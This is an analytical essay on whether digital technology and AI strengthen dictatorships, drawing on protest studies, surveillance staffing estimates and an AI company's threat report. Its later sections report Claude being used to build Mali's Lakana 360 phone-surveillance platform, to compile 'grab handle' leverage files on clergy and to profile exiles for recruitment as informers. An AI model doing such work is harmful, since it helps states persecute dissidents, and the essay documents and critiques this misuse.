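Dictatorships had fewer protests after they increased digital repression. In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 per cent chance of at least one protest with 50 or more people. A one-point rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points the following year. The number of protests fell by an estimated 6 to 10 per cent.

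Their own example shows why it is difficult to know why protests fell. After a fraudulent election in Cambodia in 2013, thousands protested. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, and set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for hostile posts. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, which could easily have frightened people out of protesting on its own.

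### More violence, not less

Digital tools might let a ruler prevent protests with less torture and killing, or they might help him find more people to torture and kill. Frantz and colleagues compared one-year changes in digital repression with one-year changes in an index of torture and political killings by the state, and found that the two rose together. The result held when they left out countries in civil war and years in which a regime collapsed.

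They give the example of Egypt, where the government broke into its critics' phones, read their files and emails, and saw whom they had contacted. It then arrested at least 33 opposition figures it had targeted this way. Xu similarly found that counties with camera pilots detained more political prisoners.

Frantz and colleagues also argue that digital tools help governments target violence more precisely, so they have less need to use it indiscriminately. Their index can't confirm this, because it measures how much violence a state commits, not how carefully the state chooses its victims. But digital repression clearly did not generally replace the older kind.

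### Do the regimes last longer?

Between 1946 and 2000, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years. Since then, it has lasted almost 25. Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression helps explain this increase, and got different results from two comparisons.

The first study compares different regimes. In any given year, a dictatorship had about a 3.7 per cent chance of collapsing. Regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. Over a decade, that difference would raise a regime's chance of surviving from about 69 per cent to 78 per cent. However, the result was not statistically significant with two other standard methods.

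The second comparison follows each regime over time to test whether it became safer after increasing digital repression. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The researchers say they can't establish whether digital repression causes regimes to last.

The second comparison is more informative for a ruler deciding what to buy, because regimes differ in ways that affect both their internet policy and their survival. Saudi Arabia has one of the highest scores for digital repression, but its regime, which the study dates to 1927, had lasted about seventy years before the internet could have helped it. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest score, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters brought it down in 2011.

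The way dictatorships fall is another reason to doubt that the 1.3 points come from suppressing protest. Between 2001 and 2017, protests brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell, and elections, many of them held amid mass protests, brought down about as many. If digital repression cut protests by 10 per cent and reduced both kinds of collapse in proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would fall by only about 0.2 points. Digital repression might protect rulers in other ways, such as by helping them monitor their own officials. But the remaining 1.1 points could just as easily arise because strong governments tend both to last and to control the internet.

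### Fewer protests and hidden opposition

These studies all count protests, violence or collapses, and none measures how many people want the government to go. If people are hiding their opinions, as Kuran described, opposition could stay constant or even grow while protests become rarer.

Shortly before the 2022 demonstrations, a man named Peng unfurled two banners calling for an end to lockdowns and for the right to vote. His protest would have been a single incident in an event count, a very poor guide to how many people agreed with him.

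Guo's neighbourhood agents can prevent protests in different ways, which a count of protests doesn't distinguish. If an agent gets a resident's complaint settled, she may have no reason left to protest. If he warns her that she will lose her job for complaining again, she may stay at home and hate the government more than before.

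## Does the same technology help dissenters as much?

A woman who hates her government but stays at home may believe that hardly anyone agrees with her. If she then sees thousands of strangers posting the same complaint, or live video of a crowd three streets away, she learns that she was wrong. In Kuran's model, such news can start a revolution.

In *From the web to the streets*, Ruijgrok describes four ways internet access could lead to protest in an authoritarian state. The internet makes it easier for opposition groups to communicate, changes what people think of their government, makes potential protesters less uncertain about what others will do, and spreads dramatic pictures, as in Tunisia's revolution of 2010–2011.

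Easy communication also makes leaders less important. In Granovetter's square, the police could stop a protest of 100 people by removing the second person. In an online group of 100,000 people with the same spread of thresholds, about 1,000 would protest even if nobody else did, and the police would have to find all of them to be sure that nothing happened. But many members of an online group will post an angry message and stay at home. The case that technology helps dissenters therefore depends on whether connected people actually protest more.

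### Durov's fellow students

Cities with many social media users also tend to differ in other ways that affect protest, such as having more students. To separate the effect of social media from these differences, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used a chance feature of how VK, Russia's most popular social network, spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join, who then drew in friends and relatives at home. Cities that had sent more students to the university while Durov studied there therefore had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students several years earlier or later had no such effect.

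In December 2011, fraud in a parliamentary election set off protests across Russia. The researchers compared 625 cities, using only the differences in VK use that came from Durov's fellow students. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised a city's chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

The *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reports that 58 of the cities had the wrong coordinates. The researchers' model took account of each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, these two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and including both made the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use too weak to be useful. When the researchers used driving distances instead of straight-line distances, their estimates were 4.3 points for the chance of a protest, with a plausible range of about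 2 to 12, and 18 per cent for the number of protesters, with a plausible range of about 1 to 50.

Changing a model after it fails is a reason for some suspicion. But the results are similar if the model includes just one of the two original distances. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years also still had more protests when the researchers used the corrected coordinates. VK probably increased protest, but the exact figure is unreliable. A plain comparison of cities with more and fewer users gives an effect of only about half a point.

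VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to organise, rather than turning people against the government. Enikolopov and colleagues found that it increased votes for the ruling party and its presidential candidates, and that posts on the site were not, on average, hostile to the government. Among larger cities, there was less protest where users were split between VK and Facebook. People could read about the fraud on either network, but they couldn't easily make plans with friends on the other one. VK also increased protest only once its use passed a certain level, as we would expect if people were waiting for enough others to join.

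So VK may have pleased the conformists and helped the dissenters at the same time. A ruler who looked only at opinion polls would have missed the danger, because in the weeks before the election, people in cities with more VK users were, if anything, less likely to say that they might protest.

### Phones in a recession

Simple mobile phones can have a similar effect. *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) compared small areas across the continent between 1998 and 2012, as 2G coverage spread. Richer or more urban areas might be more likely to get both phone masts and protests, so the researchers used lightning to separate the effect of phones from these other differences. Storms damage phone equipment, so areas with more lightning got coverage more slowly. Before mobile phones arrived, lightning had no relationship with protest.

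Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on how the researchers counted protests. The effect was larger in cities, in non-democracies, and where the government controlled the traditional media.

Manacorda and Tesei found that people with phones reacted more strongly to the state of the economy and to whether their neighbours were protesting. They attribute about half the effect to better information and half to better coordination. This differs from the Russian result, perhaps because many Africans had no other independent source of news, while Russians could read about the election fraud in several places.

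Neither study covers a government that was skilled at using the same network to fight back. The African data end before most people had mobile internet, and Russia's government had left the internet fairly free. It began censoring much more aggressively after the protests of 2011 and 2012. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data about people organising protests in Ukraine.

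### Protests that start and protests that spread

The political scientists Nils Weidmann and Espen Rød studied protests in 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012, according to *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023). They found that in autocracies, protests were less likely to occur in cities with more internet traffic. But once a protest had begun, the internet helped it continue and spread to other places, according to a review of their book at PRIO.

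One reason may be that the police have more time before a protest begins. They can read messages, block a website or call the person who seems to be organising it. After a crowd has formed, thousands of people may see a video before a censor decides whether to delete it, and learn that others have already taken the risk.

Ruijgrok got the opposite result for the start of protests. In more than 130 countries between 1990 and 2013, authoritarian states had more protests when more of their people used the internet. Ruijgrok counted people who had recently been online, while Weidmann and Rød counted internet addresses in a city, which show how much equipment is connected.

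Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. *Modelling temporal dynamics* extends Ruijgrok's comparison to 151 countries and to 2020. Up to 2010, countries that weren't democracies had more protests as internet use grew. After 2010, further growth in internet use made no difference, although growth in mobile subscriptions was still associated with slightly more protest. The study's explanation is that the internet at first spread faster than governments could learn to control it, but they caught up after seeing what it could do in Iran, Russia and the Arab world.

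This is plausible, but the same pattern could appear even if governments had learned nothing. Students and city-dwellers usually got online first, and they are among the people most likely to protest. People who first got online in 2016 may have been much less interested in politics than those who did in 2006.

### When both sides get better tools

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) presents a model in which technology makes both organising and repression easier, and the two effects usually don't cancel out.

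The model has two players, a government and an opposition group. The government chooses *r*, the effort it puts into preventive repression, which means monitoring, censoring or otherwise stopping opponents before they can organise. The opposition chooses *p*, the effort it puts into organising. They choose at the same time, so each has to guess the other's choice.

*S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it gets going. *G*(*p*) is the chance that the opposition brings down the government if it isn't stopped. The government therefore falls with probability

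[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*)

Each side wants to win but also has to pay for its effort, and better technology makes effort cheaper for both.

The government and the opposition react to each other in opposite ways. The government represses more when it expects more dissent, because it has more to gain from prevention. The opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore gives the government reason to repress more, both because repression is easier and because the opposition might otherwise become more active. Technology also makes it easier for the opposition to organise, but the repression it expects is a reason to do less.

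A simple version shows how this can turn out. Let *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and let the level of technology be *t*. Suppose the government's effort costs *r*²/2*t* and the opposition's costs *p*²/2*t*, so that doubling *t* halves the cost of any given effort for both. Each side's best choice, given the other's, is then

*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²)

| Level of technology | Chance that the government stops the opposition early | Chance that the opposition wins if it isn't stopped | Chance that the government falls |
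|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In this example, the first improvement in technology puts the government in more danger, and later ones make it safer. This resembles the change that seems to have happened around 2010, but the percentages depend on the costs chosen here, and other choices could give a different pattern. In Dragu and Lupu's general model, the chance that the government falls may go up or down. Only the first column of results must rise, and it does so even if the new technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds by putting more effort into prevention.

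The result assumes that a government represses more when it expects more dissent. A government that expected trouble might instead offer concessions, but the model doesn't include that option. The model also assumes that repression discourages the opposition and never provokes it. If news of arrests brings angry people onto the streets, the opposition may not cut back as repression grows.

The model also assumes that the opposition can't hide. The government's chance of stopping it early depends only on how hard the government tries, so technology can make organising easier but not harder to detect. In reality, encrypted messages make organising harder to detect. If they also made each hour of police work less effective, a government could put more effort into prevention and still stop fewer opposition groups.

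Even so, the model shows a real problem with judging technology by the protests we can see. Suppose researchers study 20 protest movements that used social media and find that half succeeded. They will have missed any movement that the police broke up while it was still five people in a private chat. Dragu and Lupu add that a fall in police shootings of protesters could be bad news, because the government might have become better at preventing protests.

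### The cost of cutting the network

Dragu and Lupu also show that a government would like to block technology that helps only its opponents and allow technology that helps only itself, such as facial recognition. But most technology helps both sides. A phone network that carries plans for a protest also carries wage payments, orders for goods and messages between officials.

In *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, the political scientist Steven Feldstein asks how rulers can have the economic growth and the information about public opinion that a connected society provides without losing political control. He calls this problem the "digital dilemma". Shutting down the internet stops some protesters from communicating, but it also stops shops from taking payments. It can also deprive the police of information, because they can't read messages that nobody can send.

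Governments deal with online dissent in different ways. Thailand blocks websites and prosecutes people for what they write, but has stopped short of shutting down the internet, which would damage its economy and anger the middle class. Cameroon's president cut off internet access in the restive English-speaking region and left the rest of the country connected. Ethiopia kept its telecom company state-owned so that it could slow or limit access. Other governments leave the internet mostly open and harass their critics on it. China, unlike most countries, had a market large enough to support its own search engines and social networks, which follow the government's rules, so it could keep most of the internet's economic benefit.

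Feldstein thinks the overall trend favours governments, but that their usual methods take years to build and can fail quickly once a protest is under way. He cites Armenia, Sudan and the Gambia as places where online protest movements won.

North Korea has largely avoided the dilemma by never connecting most of its people to the internet. They can use a domestic network of approved websites, and millions have mobile phones, but ordinary phones can't reach the internet or call abroad. Researchers who examined North Korean devices found software that takes screenshots the owner can view but not delete. Such a device helps the government watch people but does very little to help them organise. Meanwhile, the state's hackers use the global internet to steal money.

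Isolation badly hurts a country that wants to trade, although North Korea's poverty has other causes too, including central planning and sanctions. North Korea also gives up some of the information that China gets from letting people complain online, and relies heavily on neighbours who report on each other. Some information still gets in, because smugglers bring foreign films across the border on memory cards and people who live near China use Chinese phones illegally.

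Few rulers could adopt this system now. North Koreans have never had the open internet, but people elsewhere use it every day, and their governments would have to take it away.

### Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they hadn't registered with the authorities. Young people had already been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. The block also cut many families off from relatives working abroad. TikTok had registered and stayed online, and some people used virtual private networks to reach the blocked sites. On 8 September large crowds gathered in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. Thousands of people then debated his replacement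 on Discord, a group chat platform, and many backed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on 12 September.

This fits the digital dilemma well. By blocking the platforms, the government gave people who had been ignoring politics a reason to be angry. The killings gave them a much stronger one, so the block doesn't fully explain Oli's fall. Nepal's government was also elected, though unpopular, and had no extensive surveillance system, so its fall is a weak test of what protesters could achieve under a dictatorship.

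In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. A loose youth movement called Gen Z Madagascar organised online and borrowed symbols from Nepal's protesters, although most people in Madagascar don't use the internet. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government within days, but the protests continued. On 11 October soldiers from an elite unit called CAPSAT refused to act against the protesters and joined them, and the army took power three days later. The same unit had helped to install Rajoelina in 2009, before most people in Madagascar had heard of social media. Social media probably helped to get crowds into the streets in 2025 and keep them there for more than two weeks, but Rajoelina lost power when the soldiers changed sides.

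In Iran, by contrast, mass protests in January 2026 did not bring down the government. Shopkeepers in Tehran had started them on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed, and they spread across the country. On 8 January the government cut almost all internet access, and over the following days its forces killed protesters on a huge scale. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups gave far higher figures. Some people sent out videos through smuggled Starlink terminals, which connect by satellite, and the authorities tried to jam them.

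The Iranian government let the protests run for eleven days before it cut the network, which suggests that it took the drawbacks of a shutdown seriously. The blackout made it harder for people to coordinate and to see what was happening in other cities, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the shooting. Without loyal troops, the shutdown might have failed, as Nepal's did.

All three protests grew large, which is consistent with Weidmann and Rød's finding that the internet helps protests spread once they begin. The three cases can't show whether the internet makes protests more likely to begin, because they include only protests that the government failed to prevent.

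### The same AI with different files

An organiser can now use AI for work that once required a small staff. A language model can turn a long report on corruption into a leaflet, translate it into a minority language, or help a volunteer set up a private message board. The police can use the same model. If it doubled what each side could do for the same cost, the balance between them might seem unchanged.

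The simple model above shows why the same technology might not help dissenters as much. Both sides start at a technology level of 1, which gives a 25 per cent chance that the government falls, and AI then raises the level to 2 for one side or both.

| Who benefits from AI | Chance that the government stops the opposition early | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 25% |
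| Organisers only | 67% | 22% |
| Police only | 67% | 11% |
| Both equally | 80% | 8% |

In this example, the government ends up much safer when technology helps it and the organisers equally. Even when technology helps only the organisers, the government ends up slightly safer because it responds with so much more prevention, though it has to spend more. These numbers depend on all the model's assumptions, including that dissenters can't use technology to hide.

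AI probably helps the police more than it helps organisers, because the police have data that organisers lack. An officer with access to phone records can find out which people were near three known activists last Tuesday, but an organiser with the same software has no records to show her which members of her group have met a police officer. The police have also long had more messages and files than they had time to read, so AI that reads quickly removes one of their main obstacles. AI may help an organiser write a better leaflet, but she usually has more trouble finding people she can trust and persuading them to act first.

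Organisers have some advantages of their own. They mostly want to reach many people at once, so they don't have to pick a few individuals out of millions, which the police have found so difficult. A message that interests only one reader in 50 can still draw enough people to fill a square. Their mistakes also do less harm, since someone who gets a leaflet by mistake throws it away.

Dissenters can also obtain the state's data. After Belarus's disputed 2020 election, a hacker group called the Cyber Partisans broke into government databases and published information about police and officials. Another activist demonstrated software that could identify masked riot police. For a while, opponents could use the state's own methods to frighten its enforcers, but President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power.

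Dissenters can also lose access to AI more easily than the government can. Most people use AI through a company's servers, so an organiser loses it when the government cuts the internet, while the police can keep a model running on their own machines. She also leaves a record of everything she asks. If the company has to answer to her government, a request for help planning a march could be what first brings her to the attention of the police.

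## Can a few people with AI do the work of a secret police?

A police force that runs a language model on its own machines can use it to read intercepted messages day and night. Secret police forces used to hire large numbers of people for that kind of work, and they relied on even more informants to report things that nobody had written down.

### Officers, informers and neighbours

At the end of the 1980s the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees, according to BStU, the German agency that took charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs of about 189,000 informers in 1989. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so there was about one employee or informer for every 57 people.

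China's domestic secret police is far smaller relative to the size of the country. The government doesn't publish a figure, but the political scientist Minxin Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, uses local yearbooks and police gazetteers to estimate that the political security units of the police have between 60,000 and 100,000 officers. The last row of the table uses his estimate of the number of general informers.

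| Group | Number of people | Inhabitants per member |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi employees | 91,015 | about 175 |
| Stasi informers | about 189,000 | about 85 |
| Chinese political security officers | 60,000–100,000 | 14,000–23,000 |
| Chinese general informers | 9.8–15.4 million | about 90–140 |

China would need a secret police of 8.4 million to match the Stasi's ratio of employees to inhabitants, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). It has only about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Stasi also spied abroad and investigated crimes, and Minxin Pei's estimate relies on staff numbers from a few places. But even a large error would leave China with remarkably few officers for its population.

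The dates don't fit well with the idea that cameras and software do the work of the missing millions. The city of Puyang had just 40 political security officers, or 2.4 per cent of its police, in 1993, five years before the ministry proposed the Golden Shield.

Pei's own explanation is that the Communist Party gets other people to do the watching. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says the system relies mainly on labour and organisation. Universities, state-owned firms and neighbourhood committees keep watch on people, and general informers, most of them unpaid, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, a share close to East Germany's. The comparison is inexact because Stasi informers worked under aliases, and Pei's figure leaves out the more specialised informants whom the police recruit. Still, China seems to have reduced its need for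 officers much more than its need for informers.

Informers can report what cameras miss. People under surveillance wear masks, leave their phones at home, or turn on the television before they talk. In 2008 informers in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, told the police that teachers at a local school were trying to organise a strike over the internet, and gave them details of a planned group petition.

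Following people in person takes the most labour. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Pei estimates that the two main blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million names. Watching everyone on them this way would take 36 to 64 million people, so officials can watch only a few people this closely. He thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 per cent of the population began protesting.

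The grid workers who monitor Chinese neighbourhoods are part of the same workforce. Deng, Demes and Chen write in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State* that 93 per cent of communities had a grid system by the end of 2016. Each cell has a supervisor, a police officer and assistants, who report by phone to a command centre that can send reinforcements. One district of Beijing recruited hundreds of couriers as volunteers because they already visited every building. The reports aren't always reliable, because local officials may exaggerate or invent small problems, such as a dirty restaurant, to take credit for solving them, and sometimes don't report protests.

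Censorship takes a lot of labour too. In 2013 the social media company Sina Weibo expected each of its censors in Tianjin to review 3,000 posts an hour, little more than a second per post. By 2019 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in the city of Jinan alone. A language model could take over much of that reading, but a person would still have to visit a flat to check that a petitioner was at home.

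### A consultant in Mali

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026, which described nine influence operations, also has a chapter on surveillance. The chapter covers people linked to several governments who used Claude for spying from January to July 2026.

In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to write the software for a national surveillance platform. The customer was the state intelligence service. The platform, called Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. An officer can enter any phone number and get a written dossier on its user. The platform also recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flags those who use encryption, and uses phone data to identify people who may be meeting in secret.

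Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the platform doesn't require the officer to provide one before it generates a dossier.

Claude did most of the work of an engineering team when the consultant was building the platform, and a different model, running on local machines, now writes the dossiers that analysts would otherwise have to write. But the consultant still had to decide what to build, and the service needed access to the phone networks and the national registry of fingerprints and other identity data. Officers choose whose number to look up, and other officers make the arrests. Human rights groups and the US State Department had already reported that Mali's security services were detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

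This is probably Anthropic's strongest example of a few people doing what used to take a large team, because the service put the finished platform into use. But Anthropic doesn't report how many dossiers the service has requested or whether any led to an arrest, and it doesn't estimate how many engineers the consultant would have needed without AI.

A country with few engineers may gain more from this than China, which has many. But it won't automatically gain China's degree of control. Pei argued in 2024 that foreign governments can buy Chinese surveillance equipment but can't import the Communist Party, which has enough influence over people's working lives to recruit millions of unpaid informers. Lakana 360 can show an officer in Bamako that six phones were in the same house last night, but he may still need someone who was there to tell him what people talked about.

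### One operator and thousands of files

A second operation compiled files on religious figures for what Anthropic believes is an intelligence office of the Chinese state. One user mentioned being an information security officer for the government. The targets, some of them private citizens, included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong members.

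One operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude read material in several languages, translated and summarised it, and wrote it up in Chinese on the office's standard forms. Each form had spaces for the target's China-related activities, scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning anything officials could use to pressure the person.

Claude replaced translators and junior analysts, but someone in the office still chose the targets and designed the forms. Leverage over a person also has no effect until somebody uses it, for example by visiting a priest's brother or threatening to publish a scandal, and Claude did none of that.

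In the introduction to the chapter, Anthropic makes the much stronger claim that the unit once had many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. If that is right, it would be the best evidence so far that AI can reduce the staff of a secret police. But the detailed account of the case gives no earlier headcount or monthly total. It describes Claude only as a stand-in for a team of analysts, which the office may never have had. Anthropic may have seen messages in which the operator described the change, but it doesn't quote any.

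An "investigation" here also means a file assembled mostly from public sources. According to Pei, the political security unit of an average Chinese city collects several hundred pieces of intelligence a year. An office that writes thousands of files a month produces far more documents, but one informer's tip about next week's petition may be more useful to the police than a hundred summaries of a cardinal's speeches.

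### Daily reports for the city police

Anthropic links three more Chinese users to "stability maintenance", the government's term for preventing unrest and dissent.

The first was a city's internet police unit. It used Claude to collect posts, search a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors on politically sensitive incidents. One account it followed, Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher, publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. AI took over the browsing and writing, but the supervisors still had to read the reports and decide what to do about them.

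A police academy student used Claude to pick out ten private citizens for "control". Depending on the person, this could mean stopping them from delivering a petition, summoning them for an intimidating talk, or closely watching their movements and messages. Choosing the ten took a single request, but controlling them would take far longer, and would occupy 50 people if local officials assigned a five-person team to each.

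The third user, a local state security bureau, had Claude write daily briefings about dissidents abroad and then turned the routine into a manual for other staff. The manual is evidence that AI had become part of the office's ordinary work, because people seldom write instructions for colleagues about something they have tried only once.

A contractor ran a similar service, apparently for government clients in China. It turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings that ranked each item by political sensitivity. One person could read that many articles in a morning, so the contractor probably saved a salary or two, which is far from replacing the Stasi.

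These briefings may mostly repeat what officials already believe. The state security bureau's reports described major human rights organisations as hostile forces and treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The contractor had Claude put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". Local officials in China have long told their superiors what they want to hear, and AI can help them do it faster. AI could in principle report protests that grid workers hide to protect their careers, but the people writing its instructions have careers to protect too, and they told it which conclusions to reach.

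### 6,388 people in Iran

An organisation in Iran with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic links the organisation with high confidence to the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. A second unit, in the city of Qom, worked separately but used the same central system for keeping files on people. Each file has an "action" tab and fields for the person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

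The first unit used Claude to make the central system easier to use and to analyse 155,216 tweets. From these it picked out 39 accounts belonging to opposition figures and Iranians abroad. The Qom unit used Claude in place of an engineering department to build tools for identifying who was behind an account or phone number. The organisation also vetted candidates for official posts.

The figure of 6,388 is weak evidence of what AI can do. It is the organisation's own count, and agencies like to report large numbers, as the FBI's memos about its dirty tricks showed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the profiles involved Claude. Even if they all did, that is about 26 profiles a day over 250 working days, spread among seven departments and a network of provincial offices. An organisation of that size could plausibly have managed this with ordinary clerks.

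The tweets are a better example of labour saved. At ten seconds per tweet, a person would need about 430 hours to read them all, or nearly eleven 40-hour weeks. The unit ended up with 39 names, few enough for a small staff to follow closely. It is less clear that these were the right people to follow, because someone who tweets against the government under their own name is easy to find, and the organisers a ruler fears most may be more careful.

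### People who have left the country

Exiles used to be expensive to watch. A government can't put a grid worker on a street in Vancouver or summon a resident of Oslo to a police station. Its officers may not understand the local language, and sending agents abroad costs money and can cause a diplomatic row.

AI helps with language and reading. The Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three city cases because it looks like preparation for doing something at the events, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone went.

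Another operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informers in Syria to report on Uyghur units that had joined the new Syrian army. Claude used conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

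Here AI replaced a translator and a regional specialist, who would have been hard to find. But the purpose of the operation was to pay someone in Syria to report on the units. The operator had thousands of messages from these communities and a model that could read them all, but still needed a human informer. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and only the Chinese police could use those family ties.

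Exiles can also be harmed without anyone approaching them. In 2025, people linked to the Chinese state reportedly spread a fake AI-generated video of Rushan Abbas, founder of the Campaign for Uyghurs, to discredit her work. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, describe this case and argue that exiles who fear surveillance start to censor themselves, even in countries where they are free to speak. Some organisations in exile also have trouble getting bank services because automated systems flag them as suspicious, and the foreign banks involved may not know that they are aiding repression.

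Harrison and Wisniak stress that the repression of exiles predates AI, but that AI makes it faster, cheaper and wider in reach. They admit that the evidence is incomplete, since victims take a risk by coming forward and governments hide the systems they use. Their list of tools includes both ones that governments have used and ones that they could use, so it can't show how common any of this is. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, three researchers associated with the Citizen Lab, a Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists, see the same trend in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They call on the leading AI companies to help curb the misuse of American technology against people abroad.

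AI may well save a government more labour in suppressing dissent among exiles than at home, because reading, translating and writing make up more of the work when the police can't reach the target in person.

### Cheaper than what?

Almost everything known about these operations comes from one company, Anthropic. As with the influence operations, it saw only what people did with Claude, so the total amount of AI surveillance could be much larger than its cases suggest. It also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Many other officials may have tried Claude, found that it made up names, and gone back to doing the work themselves, but such failures would be unlikely to be chosen as case studies.

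Anthropic wants to appear vigilant, and it may also gain from a reputation for building models so capable that spies want them. But it makes the embarrassing admission that its model helped secret police write reports about dissidents, and some of its findings fit other evidence. For example, journalists in 2023 described a commercial surveillance product very similar to one that Anthropic later found a company building with Claude.

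The biggest gap is that nobody measured what would have happened without AI. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the harm people do with AI beyond what they would have done without it. Apart from the sentence about the religious affairs unit, its surveillance chapter doesn't compare staff or output before and after AI. To measure uplift properly, a researcher would need something like two similar police bureaus, one with AI and one without, and a count of officers and useful reports in each a year later, which a secret police is unlikely to allow.

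The closest thing to such a measurement is the change in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found after purchases of facial recognition. The software seems to have saved more labour on the street than in the office, perhaps because somebody still had to deal with what the cameras found. Language models are useful for that kind of office work, so they might save labour where facial recognition didn't, although no study has tested this.

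Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but isn't fundamentally changing whom governments target. Individual employees and contractors are automating work that used to take teams of analysts. None of the surveillance cases in the article involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so the savings in money and labor may grow.

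Klein is right about the kinds of people on the lists. Governments targeted Tibetan Buddhists, petitioners and Iranian exiles long before language models existed. But a government can watch more of them when doing so takes less work. An office that needs a week to write a file on a religious leader will write files only on cardinals, but if it needs ten minutes, it can include a college instructor, as the religious affairs office did. Mali's platform goes further by gathering data on everyone with a phone, including millions of conformists who don't interest the service today.

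### Ten times as many files

How much labour AI could save a secret police depends on how much of the work happens at a desk. Let *p* be the share of the staff who do desk work, and suppose AI lets one of them do what *k* used to do. To produce the same output as before, the force needs this fraction of its old staff:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*

In a hypothetical secret police force of 1,000, 400 people read, translate and write reports, while the other 600 follow suspects, meet informers, question people and make arrests. If AI made each desk worker ten times as productive, the force would need 640 people to do the same work. If AI did all the desk work by itself, the force would still need 600, which is a large reduction but far more than a few people.

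The ruler might prefer to keep all 400 at their desks and get ten times as many files. The 600 would then have ten times as many names to deal with and no more time to do it. The extra files would help only if they made it easier to choose the right names.

A few people with AI might be able to do some of the work of a secret police. If AI summaries let an officer check each file in six minutes instead of an hour, six officers instead of 60 could get through the earlier list of 108,900 suspects in a year. But if the phone records are misleading, an officer who reads a good summary of them will still reach the wrong conclusion, only faster. An informer's report would be a more independent check, but AI doesn't make informers ten times as fast.

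The force might also need fewer people in the field. A platform like Mali's can track a phone without anyone following its owner, and can reveal meetings that once only an informer would have known about. If people carry their phones everywhere, the force might need 300 people in the field instead of 600. That would be a greater change than any in Anthropic's cases, where AI mostly replaces engineers, translators and analysts.

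It would also still be a small office serving a large state, rather than a small group ruling without wide cooperation. Every operation that Anthropic describes in Mali, and every one it links to a Chinese or Iranian security agency, depended on things that only a state could supply or use. The consultant in Bamako comes closest to being a lone individual with enormous power over others. But the consultant's software would have had no data to work with if three mobile operators had not handed over their customers' calls and a government registry had not been available to match them with names.

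## Could AI free rulers from depending on soldiers and officials?

Mali's surveillance platform can show an officer where a suspect slept last night, but somebody still has to make the arrest. Every ruler needs people who will carry out such orders. The boldest version of the claim about technology is that AI could replace them, so that a ruler would no longer have to care what soldiers, officials or taxpayers thought of him.

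### Why rulers need people who might refuse

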